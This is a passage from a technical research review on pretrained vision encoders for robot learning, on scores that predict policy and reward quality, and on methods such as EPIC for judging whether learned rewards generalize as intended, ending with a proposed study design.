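Tian and colleagues changed the robot but kept the same table, whereas most research on pretrained encoders for robots keeps the same robot and changes how the room looks. This research usually doesn't use a reward. The robot learns by behaviour cloning, which means copying recorded demonstrations, and the encoder only has to supply features from which a policy can work out the next movement. The studies compare many encoders, and several look for a score, computed from the encoder alone, that predicts which policies will work. No score has done this reliably in every case. The most consistent so far is how accurately a simple model can read the positions and properties of objects from the encoder's features. None of the studies checked its encoders against people's similarity judgments, and an encoder that produces one of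 the best policies can produce one of the worst rewards.

### Fifteen encoders in altered scenes

Burns and colleagues trained policies for ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave, turning a knob and hammering a nail. For each of 15 frozen encoders, a small network learned from ten demonstrations per task to turn the encoder's features and the robot's joint readings into movements. The researchers then ran the same policies, without further training, in scenes with different lighting, different textures on objects and surfaces, or one, three or nine stray objects. Each encoder had 60 policies, covering the ten tasks, two camera angles and three random starting points. Testing each policy in ten altered scenes gave 9,000 evaluations across the 15 encoders.

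Four of the encoders came from robotics. R3M and VIP learned from first-person video of people handling things. Two versions of MVP learned largely from similar video through masked autoencoding, which trains a model to fill in hidden patches of each image. In the original scenes, R3M and VIP comfortably beat the standard encoders. Yet the best of the four ranked only seventh in the comparison, and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs performed better in the altered scenes than R3M or MVP.

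The smaller MVP encoder, trained on 700,000 frames of hands and objects, had the most striking drop, from an average success rate of 39.9% in the original scenes to 6.6% in the altered ones. Policies that did well in the original scenes usually did well in the altered ones too, but this encoder was a clear exception, which tests in the original scenes alone would not have revealed.

Training on more data did not reliably help. The small version of DINOv2 learned from a larger network trained on 142 million images, yet it performed disappointingly in both the original and the altered scenes. The type of network mattered more. Six of the seven encoders that did best in the altered scenes were vision transformers. Burns and colleagues also compared three pairs of networks, each made up of a transformer and a ResNet, an older type of network, trained on the same data in the same way. The transformer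 did much better in two pairs and about equally well in the third.

### Shape bias and object outlines

Researchers measure a network's shape bias with pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. If a network names the shape in 60 pictures, the texture in 20 and something else in the rest, its shape bias is 60 / 80 = 75%. Shape bias is the only human-like trait that Burns and colleagues measured, and it predicted success in altered scenes only among the ResNets. For example, a ResNet trained with the DINO method had a strong shape bias and a transformer trained the same way did not, but the transformer did much better when the scene changed.

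There is little evidence for the ResNet result. Burns and colleagues measured shape bias only for encoders that already had a published ImageNet classifier, which left three ResNets and seven transformers. Three networks would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

Their preferred score measures how closely a vision transformer's attention matches the outlines of objects. Alongside the patches of an image, the transformer keeps one vector that summarizes the whole image. In the last layer, each patch has a weight in that summary, and together the weights form a map. The researchers turned this map into an outline and compared it with the object outlines that people marked in PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs. The score is the Jaccard index, which is the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If a mug covers 40 patches and the transformer's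 outline covers 50, 30 of them on the mug, the index is 30 / 60 = 0.5.

Among the ten vision transformers, a higher index was strongly associated with higher success in altered scenes. The transformers with the highest index also kept the highest success as the number of stray objects grew, even though a network that separates objects well could attend to the stray ones. In an illustration by Burns and colleagues, stray objects cut success by 37% for an encoder whose attention follows objects and by 85% for one whose attention doesn't.

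The comparison between the two scores is not quite even, because the index covered all ten transformers and shape bias covered only seven. The three missing ones were all masked autoencoders, including both versions of MVP. If masked autoencoders as a group have unfocused attention and cope badly with visual change, much of the index's correlation could come from the gap between them and the other transformers. Comparing both scores on the same seven transformers would show how much of it does.

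Burns and colleagues also tested two encoders on a real two-armed robot that had to pick up a screwdriver. They trained each policy on 50 demonstrations, then moved the screwdriver and changed the direction of the light. The policy that started from MoCo v3, which has a high index, succeeded in four of ten attempts, and the MVP policy succeeded in none. If the two were equally good, a difference this large would occur about 9% of the time. The failures are more informative. The MVP policy could not find the screwdriver, whereas the MoCo v3 policy found it reliably but often gripped it at the wrong point. This is consistent with attention to objects being what matters, although the two encoders also differ in their training data and method.

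### Whether an outline is a human judgment

People drew the outlines, so the Jaccard index measures agreement with people in some sense. Annotators also decide which objects to mark, so a network scores lower if it attends to something they left out.

But a mug's edge depends mostly on the mug. A depth sensor would find nearly the same edge, and so would someone who had never seen a mug. Outlines and similarity judgments don't determine each other. In the example of the four photographs, Encoder A put the mug much closer to the sponge than people did, and its attention could match every object's outline perfectly without changing that distance. The index therefore supports the view that a robot needs to pick objects out of the scene, but it isn't evidence either way about a human-like sense of similarity.

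Outlines come closer to capturing human judgment when someone has to choose them for the task. *Robots Pre-train Robots* (2024) compared the image regions that most influence a network with the regions that matter for the manipulation, and averaged the Jaccard index over the dataset. This score had a correlation of 0.93 with robot performance. Choosing the regions is a judgment about relevance, much like the one Bobu and colleagues want the robot's features to reflect. For the kitchen owner, the relevant regions would be the cups and the gripper, but the score still wouldn't show whether she wants the cups moved one at a time.

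Outlines alone are also a poor input for a policy. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) compared encoders that describe a scene as a set of objects with encoders that describe the whole image or each patch. The object-based encoders matched or beat the best of the others, and one reached 56% success on a real robot. But a method that segmented objects with a dedicated network and described each with DINOv2 failed to learn effective control.

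### Testing the predictors elsewhere

*Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* retested the earlier scores on nine encoders in four simulated settings. For a new score, the researchers trained a single linear layer on each frozen encoder to predict the scene's state from an image. This state included each object's position, orientation, size and material, the lighting, and the robot's joint angles and gripper position. The simulator supplies the correct values, so no one has to label the images. The table gives the correlation between each score and the success rate of policies trained on the encoders.

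| Score | Meta-World | RoboCasa | SimplerEnv, Google robot | SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating objects from background | −0.27 | 0.53 | −0.48 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Shape bias | −0.91 | −0.29 | 0.63 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.59 | 0.24 | −0.66 | −0.25 | −0.02 |
| Reading the state of the scene | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

With nine encoders, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 in either direction to be significant. Only one of the 12 results for the three older scores does. In that result, from Meta-World, encoders that relied more on shape tended to do worse, which is the opposite of what we would expect if human-like vision helped.

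These results seriously weaken the case for the segmentation score, but they don't refute Burns and colleagues. Their claim was about vision transformers, and the nine encoders include two ResNets and an image generator. They also measured success after deliberately changing the scene, whereas most of the newer results come from scenes like those in training. The exception is RoboCasa, where training and test differ greatly, and the segmentation score had its best result there.

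The evidence that state prediction helps policies goes beyond correlation. When the researchers trained five encoders in Meta-World to predict the state during policy learning, success rose for all five, by 2.8 to 7.2 percentage points. For five encoders, state prediction in simulation also correlated strongly with success on two real robot-arm tasks, with 100 attempts per task.

An encoder with a high score of this kind would suit the cup rule well. If a reward head can read the position of every cup from each frame, it can work out from a series of frames how many are moving. The same encoder might not suit the owner who wants her cups full. The list of properties doesn't include fullness, so an encoder could predict everything on the list and still represent a full cup and an empty one identically.

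### Different jobs, different encoders

The ranking of encoders also changes with the task. *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex* (Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) compared frozen encoders on 17 tasks, ranging from walking to finding objects in unfamiliar buildings. The table gives success rates on four groups of tasks, with a randomly weighted network for comparison.

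| Encoder | Robot hand | Arm at a table | Finding a named object | Driving up and picking up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 73.3 | 96.0 | 22.7 | 33.2 |
| MVP, large | 53.3 | 87.5 | 55.0 | 65.4 |
| CLIP | 47.3 | 75.5 | 56.6 | 49.8 |
| Random weights, large | 2.7 | 0.5 | 19.3 | 20.6 |

R3M was the best encoder for the hand and arm tasks but barely better than random weights at finding a named object. A single agreement score for each encoder could not have predicted both results. The researchers then trained their own encoder, VC-1, on ImageNet and more than 4,000 hours of first-person video. It beat the best existing encoder by 1.2% on average but did worse than others on some tasks. Adapting VC-1 to each kind of task helped more, and the adapted versions equalled or beat the best earlier results on all seven groups of tasks.

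### Encoders inside larger robot models

Since 2024, much of this work has moved to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and on a harder version with altered scenes. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which introduced that version, argues that success in familiar settings often reflects interpolation between training examples.

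*V-JEPA Policy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared encoders while keeping the policy and training budget fixed. V-JEPA 2.1, which learned by predicting the features of hidden parts of videos, did best, ahead of DINO-style encoders, the features of a video generator and an encoder built for understanding video. Its lead grew when the scenes changed. The policy built on it succeeded 97.25% of the time on LIBERO and 79.25% on LIBERO-Plus.

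Much of the remaining loss had little to do with the encoder. Zhang and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and first trained the part of the policy that predicts what will happen next, using general video of robots at work. Success on LIBERO-Plus rose 12 points to 91.5%, whereas training for longer on the original demonstrations raised it to only 81.64%. A comparison that varies only the encoder can miss gains this large from the rest of the policy.

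Researchers disagree about whether to freeze the encoder. In *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker* (2024), policies built on four frozen encoders, including R3M and MVP, did an average of 42% worse than policies trained together with their encoders, and the gap was larger on harder tasks. In *VEGA* (2026), a vision-language-action model with a frozen DINOv2 did worst on both tasks tested. A frozen version of DINOv2 that carries more information about three-dimensional space did better. The model using it succeeded 35% of the time on a bell-pressing task, compared with 20% for a model pretrained on far more robot data.

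Other results favour preserving an encoder's pretrained features. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) reports that two well-known models became substantially more robust to changed backgrounds and other visual variation when training preserved these features. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026), frozen DINOv2 features made an agent much less sensitive to lighting, sky and the look of objects. The best agent's remaining failures came mainly from new surfaces, which would be a problem on the friend's dark counter. Earlier work had found no such benefit from frozen encoders. The researchers list three possible reasons that they did not test, including that the earlier scenes looked less like real rooms.

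The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Training the encoder with the policy helps it learn details of the particular task, while the studies that favour freezing or preserving the encoder tested mainly on changed scenes. *VEGA* does not fit this pattern neatly, but it covers two tasks, which is too few to settle the matter.

The choice of encoder may also matter less than it seems, if small corrections are enough. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) traces most of the loss under visual change to shifts in the model's features for spatial layout. Lightly adjusting those features using a single example restored much of the performance under new camera angles and other visual changes. One demonstration in the friend's kitchen might help the robot more than a better encoder would.

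### When the encoder supplies the reward

In a cloned policy, a network trained on top of the encoder can pick out useful features and ignore the rest. A reward that measures how close the robot's video is to a good one can't do this, because it uses the encoder's distances as they are. *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods* (Hu, Wang et al., 2023) tested whether the same encoders suit both, using 14 frozen encoders on 21 simulated tasks. The robot learned by behaviour cloning in one set of experiments and by reinforcement learning from a visual reward in another. The reward compared the robot's frames with one expert demonstration through optimal transport, the matching method that RAPL uses.

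The encoders ranked very differently with the visual reward than with cloning. R3M was the best encoder for cloning over all the tasks, but with the visual reward it succeeded only about 25% of the time and ranked second from last. MAE, a masked autoencoder, scored close to zero in all three simulators. The encoders that did well, such as MoCo v2 and DINO, had been trained to give similar features to differently altered views of the same picture. Two of the encoders that RAPL outperformed in its experiments were R3M and MVP, which is also a masked autoencoder. MoCo v2 would probably have been harder to beat.

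To find out why MAE failed, Hu and colleagues matched frames between two expert videos of a robot opening a door. With MoCo v2, frames matched those from the same stage of the other video, while with MAE, almost all frames were about equally similar. Suppose such an encoder puts a robot holding the door handle at a distance of 0.30 from the demonstration's final frame, and a robot moving its arm in empty space at 0.31. Their rewards would differ by only 0.01, which gives reinforcement learning almost no signal. A cloned policy could still do well if the small differences between frames were consistent, since its own network can amplify them.

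Nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet predicted success with the visual reward, with a correlation of 0.91. This score is the accuracy from labelling each photograph according to the labelled photographs closest to it in the encoder's features. Like the reward, it uses distances directly. It is also a rough measure of agreement with people, because an encoder scores well if it places photographs closer to those that people gave the same label than to other photographs. Of all the results on robots and general-purpose encoders, this one comes closest to supporting the idea that human-like similarity makes a better reward.

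The 0.91 correlation covers only encoders pretrained on ImageNet, so it leaves out R3M. It may also depend heavily on MAE, an outlier with a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 27.4% and almost no success. Hu and colleagues did not change the look of the scenes, so their result shows only that the score predicts how well a reward works where the demonstration took place. Labels are also only a rough measure of similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no relation between ordinary ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people's odd-one-out choices, though they did not measure accuracy by nearest neighbours.

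For cloning, success was correlated with a different score, which measures how well a linear layer can read the scene's state from an encoder's features. Hu and colleagues trained such a layer for each encoder in one simulated kitchen, and its error had a correlation of −0.78 with success. This is an early, smaller version of the state-reading result. A good policy needs the state information to be somewhere in the features, while a distance-based reward needs it to dominate the distances.

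The study's results also suggest that reinforcement learning can be an unreliable way to compare encoders. When the robots learned from the simulator's own reward, repeating the Meta-World experiment with new random starting points changed some encoders' success by as much as 25 percentage points. CLIP did extremely well in Meta-World but came last in Robosuite, another simulator. Results varied much less with the visual reward.

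*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) proposes a score meant to cover both uses, which the researchers compute without running the robot. "Alignment" here does not refer to human judgments or values. The score correlates with success for 12 vision-language-action models, and the researchers report the same for frozen encoders in both cloning and visual-reward learning. On real robots, the correlation was 0.83 over only five policies. The reported p-value of 0.041 holds only for a one-sided test, and the two-sided value would be about 0.08.

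*ST-WAM* (2026) also used triplets, but took the right answers from the state of the task instead of from human judges. Its triplets of video frames tested whether an encoder keeps frames of the same state together when their appearance changes, and separates frames of different states. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, did both better than the compressed image codes that video generators use. In the kitchen, a triplet might contain one moving cup in bright light, one moving cup in dim light, and three moving cups in bright light. The two frames with one moving cup would be the right match, but a person asked casually which two pictures look most alike might well pick the two bright ones.

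Distances in an encoder's features also help predict what will transfer. *Beyond End-Task Success* (2026) studied robots that look up a stored experience resembling the current scene and reuse it. For policies that work from images, the distance between the stored and current scenes predicted whether the reuse would succeed. A successful pairing had a smaller distance than a failed one 85% to 96% of the time when only appearance had changed, and 70% to 91% of the time when the layout had changed. Yet choosing the closest experience helped little. This could happen if, for example, two stored experiences are both close to a bright scene, where both work, and both far from a dim scene, where both fail. Distance then separates successes from failures perfectly but doesn't help the robot choose between the two experiences.

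In the same study, a robot replayed 50 recorded sets of movements exactly, without looking at the scene. A recording's success rate in its own scene had almost no correlation with its success rate in other scenes (rank correlation −0.04). Seven recordings succeeded at least 80% of the time in the scene where they were made and at most 45% of the time elsewhere.

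## How to tell whether a reward generalized as intended

Researchers judge learned rewards in at least five ways, and a reward can do well by one and badly by another. The most common measure is accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is how often the reward scores the behaviour the person chose higher on comparisons kept out of training. Researchers can also measure accuracy on comparisons from a new setting. If they know the intended reward, they can correlate the learned reward with it or compute a distance between the two. Finally, they can train a policy on the learned reward and measure its true return, the total intended reward it earns. True return in the new setting is closest to what the kitchen owner cares about, but researchers still need the other measures because a robot can fail with a good reward or succeed with a bad one.

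### One bad video in forty

Suppose the robot can deal with the cups in 40 ways, and the owner's intended reward scores them from 1 (worst) to 40 (best). The worst is to sweep all the cups off the back of the counter, where the camera can't see them. The learned reward puts the other 39 in the right order but gives the sweep the highest score because the counter looks clear.

Forty videos make 780 pairs. The learned reward wrongly ranks the sweep above each of the other 39 videos but orders the remaining 741 pairs correctly. Its accuracy is therefore 95%, yet a policy that maximizes it will sweep every time.

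A weaker search does less harm, for example if the robot considers only a random sample of the 40 ways and carries out the one with the highest learned reward.

| Ways considered | Chance of the sweep | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 20.5 |
| 2 | 5% | 26.3 |
| 5 | 12.5% | 30.2 |
| 10 | 25% | 28.3 |
| 20 | 50% | 20.0 |
| 40 | 100% | 1.0 |

The reward is useful when the robot chooses among five ways, but no better than picking at random among 20. The reward would have been 100% accurate if none of the owner's videos had shown a sweep.

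Tien and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated arm that has to touch a target. The learned reward ranked 96.6% of unseen comparisons correctly, and it gave a lower score to an arm that just folded up than to one that reached the target. But in the training data, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward. The policy trained on the learned reward folded the arm and spun it far faster than anything in that data. It succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward.

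### Accuracy at home and in new settings

Rewards with similar accuracy can lead to very different behaviour. With 7,140 training comparisons, Tien and colleagues obtained a reward with 96.2% accuracy on the reaching task, but the resulting policy succeeded 5% of the time. On the feeding task, the reward's accuracy was 96.0% and the policy succeeded 44% of the time. In their tests with noisy preferences, some rewards with 99.5% accuracy on validation comparisons led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

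A test on comparisons from a different collection is harder to pass. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used such a test on reward models that score a chatbot's replies. They had a small model label comparisons, trained a larger model on those labels, and tested both on other collections about the same broad quality, such as harmlessness. In one case, the larger model beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the collection it had trained on, which tied for the best result of any method, but by only 0.52 points on another collection. A different method beat the teacher by almost 10 points on a new collection but trailed it by nearly 16 on the collection it had trained on, so testing only on the new collection would have missed a serious loss.

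The training comparisons explain some of these failures. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), a reward generalizes well if it separates better options from worse ones by a wide margin and if the training comparisons connect the options that appear in the test. Two collections of comparisons gave fairly wide margins but connected the test options poorly, and they produced less accurate rewards than a better-connected collection did. If the owner has compared mugs only with mugs and glasses only with glasses, her answers don't show how a mug ranks against a glass.

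Accuracy under shift still has two weaknesses. Researchers choose the pairs in advance, so the pairs may not include the behaviour a policy later discovers. The collections also differ in who labelled them and under what instructions, so a drop in accuracy may mean that the new labellers wanted something else.

### Comparing the learned reward with the intended one

When the intended reward is known, the simplest check is to total both rewards for each episode in a set and correlate the totals. For the 40 videos the rank correlation is 0.85, which is fairly high even though the reward leads to the worst possible behaviour.

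Correlation can also make a good reward look bad. Suppose one reward gives the robot points only when a cup reaches the shelf. Another gives the same points, but also adds a point for every step closer to the shelf and takes one away for every step back. When the cup reaches the shelf, the extra points depend only on where it started, not on its route, so both rewards favour the same behaviour. But if starting places vary, the totals may not match well. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, compared two equivalent rewards of this kind in a simple simulation, and their result corresponds to a correlation of only 0.37. RAPL's rank correlations, which follow a reward from moment to moment within a video, have a similar weakness.

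Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore these harmless differences. It first corrects each reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. A bonus tied to a state changes the first term and the averages by opposite amounts, so it cancels. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two corrected rewards over a chosen collection of moves, called the coverage distribution. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

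Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze, where several methods learned rewards from a program that had access to the true one. They also wrote a reward called Mirage, which is identical to the true reward except that it is higher at one out-of-the-way spot than at the goal. They trained policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, and the true return of the policies.

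| Reward | Random moves | Expert's moves | Mixture of both | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The reward learned from preferences carried over to the new layout. The policy trained on it earned slightly more there than the policy trained on the true reward. That difference must come from the policy training, since no learned reward can be more accurate than the true one. Mirage looks better than the preference reward under random or expert coverage, yet it produced some of the worst policies. A mixture of the two coverages revealed Mirage's flaw because the mixture's moves sometimes passed near the false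 goal.

A theorem explains why coverage matters so much. The intended reward lost by optimizing the learned reward is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the true reward. K must be large enough that no move is more than K times as common under the best policy for either reward as in the coverage distribution. If the 40 ways of handling the cups each counted as one move and had equal weight in that distribution, a policy that always sweeps would need K = 40. If the distribution never included the sweep, no K would be large enough and the theorem would give no bound. The bound is also loose, since the factor 16 / (1 − γ) is already 1,600 at a discount of 0.99.

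*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's correction step evaluates a learned reward on moves outside its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that a small distance under EPIC, or under any measure built the same way, doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns possible in the environment.

Tien and colleagues saw the coverage problem in the feeding robot. On the preference data, a reward trained on noisy answers had a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than one trained on perfect answers (0.136 against 0.165), but on the behaviour of the trained policies its distance was larger (0.164 against 0.130). When they hid information about the food from the reward, the distance on the preference data rose from 0.165 to 0.684, and the policy's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. Data from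 the owner's kitchen may therefore be enough to detect an encoder that leaves out something important, though not one that lets the reward head learn a shortcut.

### Training a policy on the reward

The true return of a policy trained on a learned reward reflects the errors that matter in practice, because training pushes the policy toward outcomes the reward overvalues. But this measure can still be misleading. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who ranks three outcomes A, B and C in that order, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. For example, suppose the owner of a robot wants cups on the shelf, or failing that on the counter, and least of all on the floor. A robot whose reward swaps the counter and the floor will behave perfectly as long as there is a shelf, but will put the cups on the floor in a kitchen without one.

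A good reward can also lead to a bad return if training fails to find the behaviour that the reward favours. Tien and colleagues checked for this by using the learned reward to score two policies, one trained on it and one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward's score for the first policy | Learned reward's score for the second policy |
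|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Running (a simulated cheetah) | 99.7% | 33% | 86% | 190.6 | 816.0 |

In the first two tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score, so the reward was wrong. In the running task, it gave the better policy a much higher score, so the problem was in the policy training.

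Training a policy on every reward takes a lot of compute, so developers of language models would like to judge reward models by their accuracy instead. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it the "proxy gap". In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models, mainly on finding the one correct reply among four. They then had each model pick the best of 16 replies on a range of other tests, and the quality of its picks correlated at 0.87 with its original score.

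The relationship was much weaker with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models, and those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement because they came from a different base model than the one being trained. The contrast fits the table of 40 videos, in which a flawed reward is useful for choosing among a few options but harmful under a thorough search. The table doesn't capture the mismatch between base models, which is a separate problem.

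How well accuracy predicts the result also depends on the test. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies on 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variance in the policies' performance, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 for plain accuracy on one benchmark and 0.95 for a score that also checks the reward model's stated reasons. But the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, so they had little chance of predicting anything. Each paper introduced the measure that came out ahead, so other groups should repeat the comparisons.

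### How pretraining shapes what a reward does in new situations

A reward model for text usually starts as a pretrained language model, which serves as the encoder. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, isolated the effect of this starting point. They pretrained a text model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each pretrained model on the same human feedback, for a total of 25 per task and size.

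The accuracies of the 25 reward models on held-out comparisons had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, both for summaries and for helpful replies. But when one model picked the best of many new outputs, models with a different pretraining seed scored that output much lower than models with the same seed did. Two models with different pretraining seeds picked a different best output out of 16 more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made their rankings differ even more.

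All 25 models were trained on the same human feedback, so much of this disagreement came from differences in pretraining that held-out comparisons did not reveal. Several reward heads on one encoder can therefore agree in the friend's kitchen and all be wrong.

Combining reward models with different pretraining seeds helped somewhat. Summaries chosen by the average of five such models beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models that shared a seed and 85.3% for a single model. But the combined models all shared some errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists, but after reinforcement learning on the combined reward, about half of the replies were lists.

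The choice of base model can also bias rewards in a consistent direction. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. On that question, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". The same developer trained another reward model on the same preference data but built it on Meta's Llama, and it favoured versions of "Freedom".

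In training runs with identical data, the gap between the two base models narrowed early and then stopped closing, but it largely disappeared with about 100,000 comparisons. Even then, reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both. If vision encoders have similar leanings, an owner who ranks 20 videos will supply far too little feedback to override them.

Engineers therefore face a dilemma over whether to preserve what a model learned in pretraining. Le and colleagues penalized their larger models when their features moved far from the pretrained ones. In one case, this raised a model's lead over its teacher on a new collection from 0.60 to 4.41 points, and the method was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons. It didn't always help, and one model still did worse than its teacher on a new collection. But Christian and colleagues found a large gap between Llama and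 Gemma rewards even after more than 630,000 comparisons, in models whose training method preserved the base model's features. They suspect the method was partly responsible but did not test this.

Preserving pretrained features can keep a reward from relying on shortcuts in a small set of comparisons, but it can also preserve leanings that no user chose. None of these studies measured how closely the base models agreed with human similarity judgments, so they don't show whether agreement would bring the inherited leanings closer to what users want.

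### Who decides what was intended

Every measure except the person's own new judgments needs a standard to represent her intentions. In simulation, that standard is the experimenter's reward function. Gleave and colleagues note that such a function is rarely available outside benchmarks, and suggest learning a substitute from a much larger set of human data. EPIC suits this purpose because the distance between the learned and intended rewards is at most the sum of their distances from the substitute.

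A stand-in for human judges may share the learned reward's mistakes if it was trained on the same people's answers. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the learned reward, and with a language model that was not trained on them. The language model's ratings showed more cases in which further optimization made the replies worse.

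The alternative is to ask people again, in the new setting, about what the trained robot does there, and to show them enough to judge it. From the robot's camera, the sweep would look tidy to the owner, just as it scored well under the reward, so she should also see the floor behind the counter.

It also matters whom the researchers ask. The friend may like her cups stacked, but missing that isn't a failure of a reward learned from the owner. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward can be highly accurate on held-out comparisons and still fail systematically for a minority of raters. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on preferences that differ between users, and the best ranked only 70% of pairs correctly.

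The owner's preferences may also change between the first comparisons and the test. She might watch the robot spend ten minutes carrying her friend's plastic tumblers one by one and decide that two at a time is fine. If she now feels the same about her own cups, her preference has changed, and the reward learned the old one correctly. If she still wants her porcelain carried one piece at a time, she probably cared about breakage all along and the reward missed it. Asking her to repeat some of the comparisons from her own kitchen would help tell these cases apart.

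The repeats also show how consistent she is. If she gives the same answer to a repeated question 90% of the time, and her slips are random and independent, then about 5% of her answers depart from her settled preference. Even a perfect reward would therefore match only about 95% of her answers.

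## A study that could establish predictive validity

Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured hundreds of encoders' agreement with people but trained no rewards on them. Burns and colleagues changed the scene's appearance but measured neither rewards nor similarity judgments. Tian and colleagues trained rewards and changed the robot, but derived agreement from the reward they were trying to predict. A single study could measure many encoders' agreement with people, train the same kind of reward on each, change the setting, and check whether agreement predicted which rewards still worked. About 90 encoders from 30 families would be enough to detect a moderate relationship. An experiment on 15 encoders could then show whether raising agreement improves the reward.

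### The claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt a four-step procedure from psychological testing. Researchers state the inference they want to draw, list the conditions under which it holds, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to fit the evidence. Their ImageNet example suggests that the inference should be about model rankings. When other researchers built a new ImageNet test set by the original method, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs but stayed in the same order.

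The study should therefore test whether, among frozen encoders, those that agree more with people give rewards that rank higher after the setting changes. Knowing the ranking is enough for an engineer choosing an encoder. A claim about absolute success rates, such as that 60% agreement leads to 80% success, would be much harder to support.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, distinguish a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, from a construct, which they cannot. Here the criterion is how often a robot moves the friend's cups as the owner wishes, and the construct is whether an encoder sees the world as people do. If agreement with human judgments reliably predicts the criterion, engineers can use it to choose encoders even while researchers dispute what it measures. Salaudeen and colleagues also note that such a prediction can go wrong if the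 scores are too similar to reveal a relationship or if something extraneous influences the outcome.

### Encoders from many families

A family is a group of encoders that share training data, a training method and a basic design, such as the different sizes of DINOv2. The team should take three encoders from each of 30 families and choose them to cover a wide range of agreement with human judgments, because a narrow range weakens the correlation the study needs to detect. Suppose the correlation between agreement and reward quality is 0.5 across all available encoders. If the chosen ones have agreement scores only half as spread out, the correlation among them drops to about 0.28, and detecting it takes about 100 encoders instead of 29.

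Using public encoders can also obscure a real relationship. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 networks on 12 collections of photographs. When they trained every network with the same settings, ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the accuracy of simple classifiers built on the frozen features. When they used publicly released versions, the correlation was low and not significant. Four common training settings caused the difference. They changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but together they affected the usefulness of the features about as much as replacing the worst network with the best.

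Some families should therefore consist of encoders that the team trains itself, changing one thing at a time. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, provide a way to vary agreement like this. They took the features of a pretrained network and found the direction along which ImageNet photographs differed most. Splitting the photographs at the median along that direction gave two classes, and splitting along two more directions gave eight. They then trained networks from scratch to predict these classes, changing only the labels and keeping the architecture, photographs and training recipe the same.

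Networks trained on as few as eight classes agreed with people's odd-one-out choices much better than a matching network trained on the usual 1,000. They also beat every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. But an eight-class label carries at most three bits about a photograph, so training does little to make the network represent details such as how full a cup is. These networks are therefore an unusually good test of whether general agreement is enough for a good reward. If it is, they should still give better rewards than matching networks trained on 1,000 classes.

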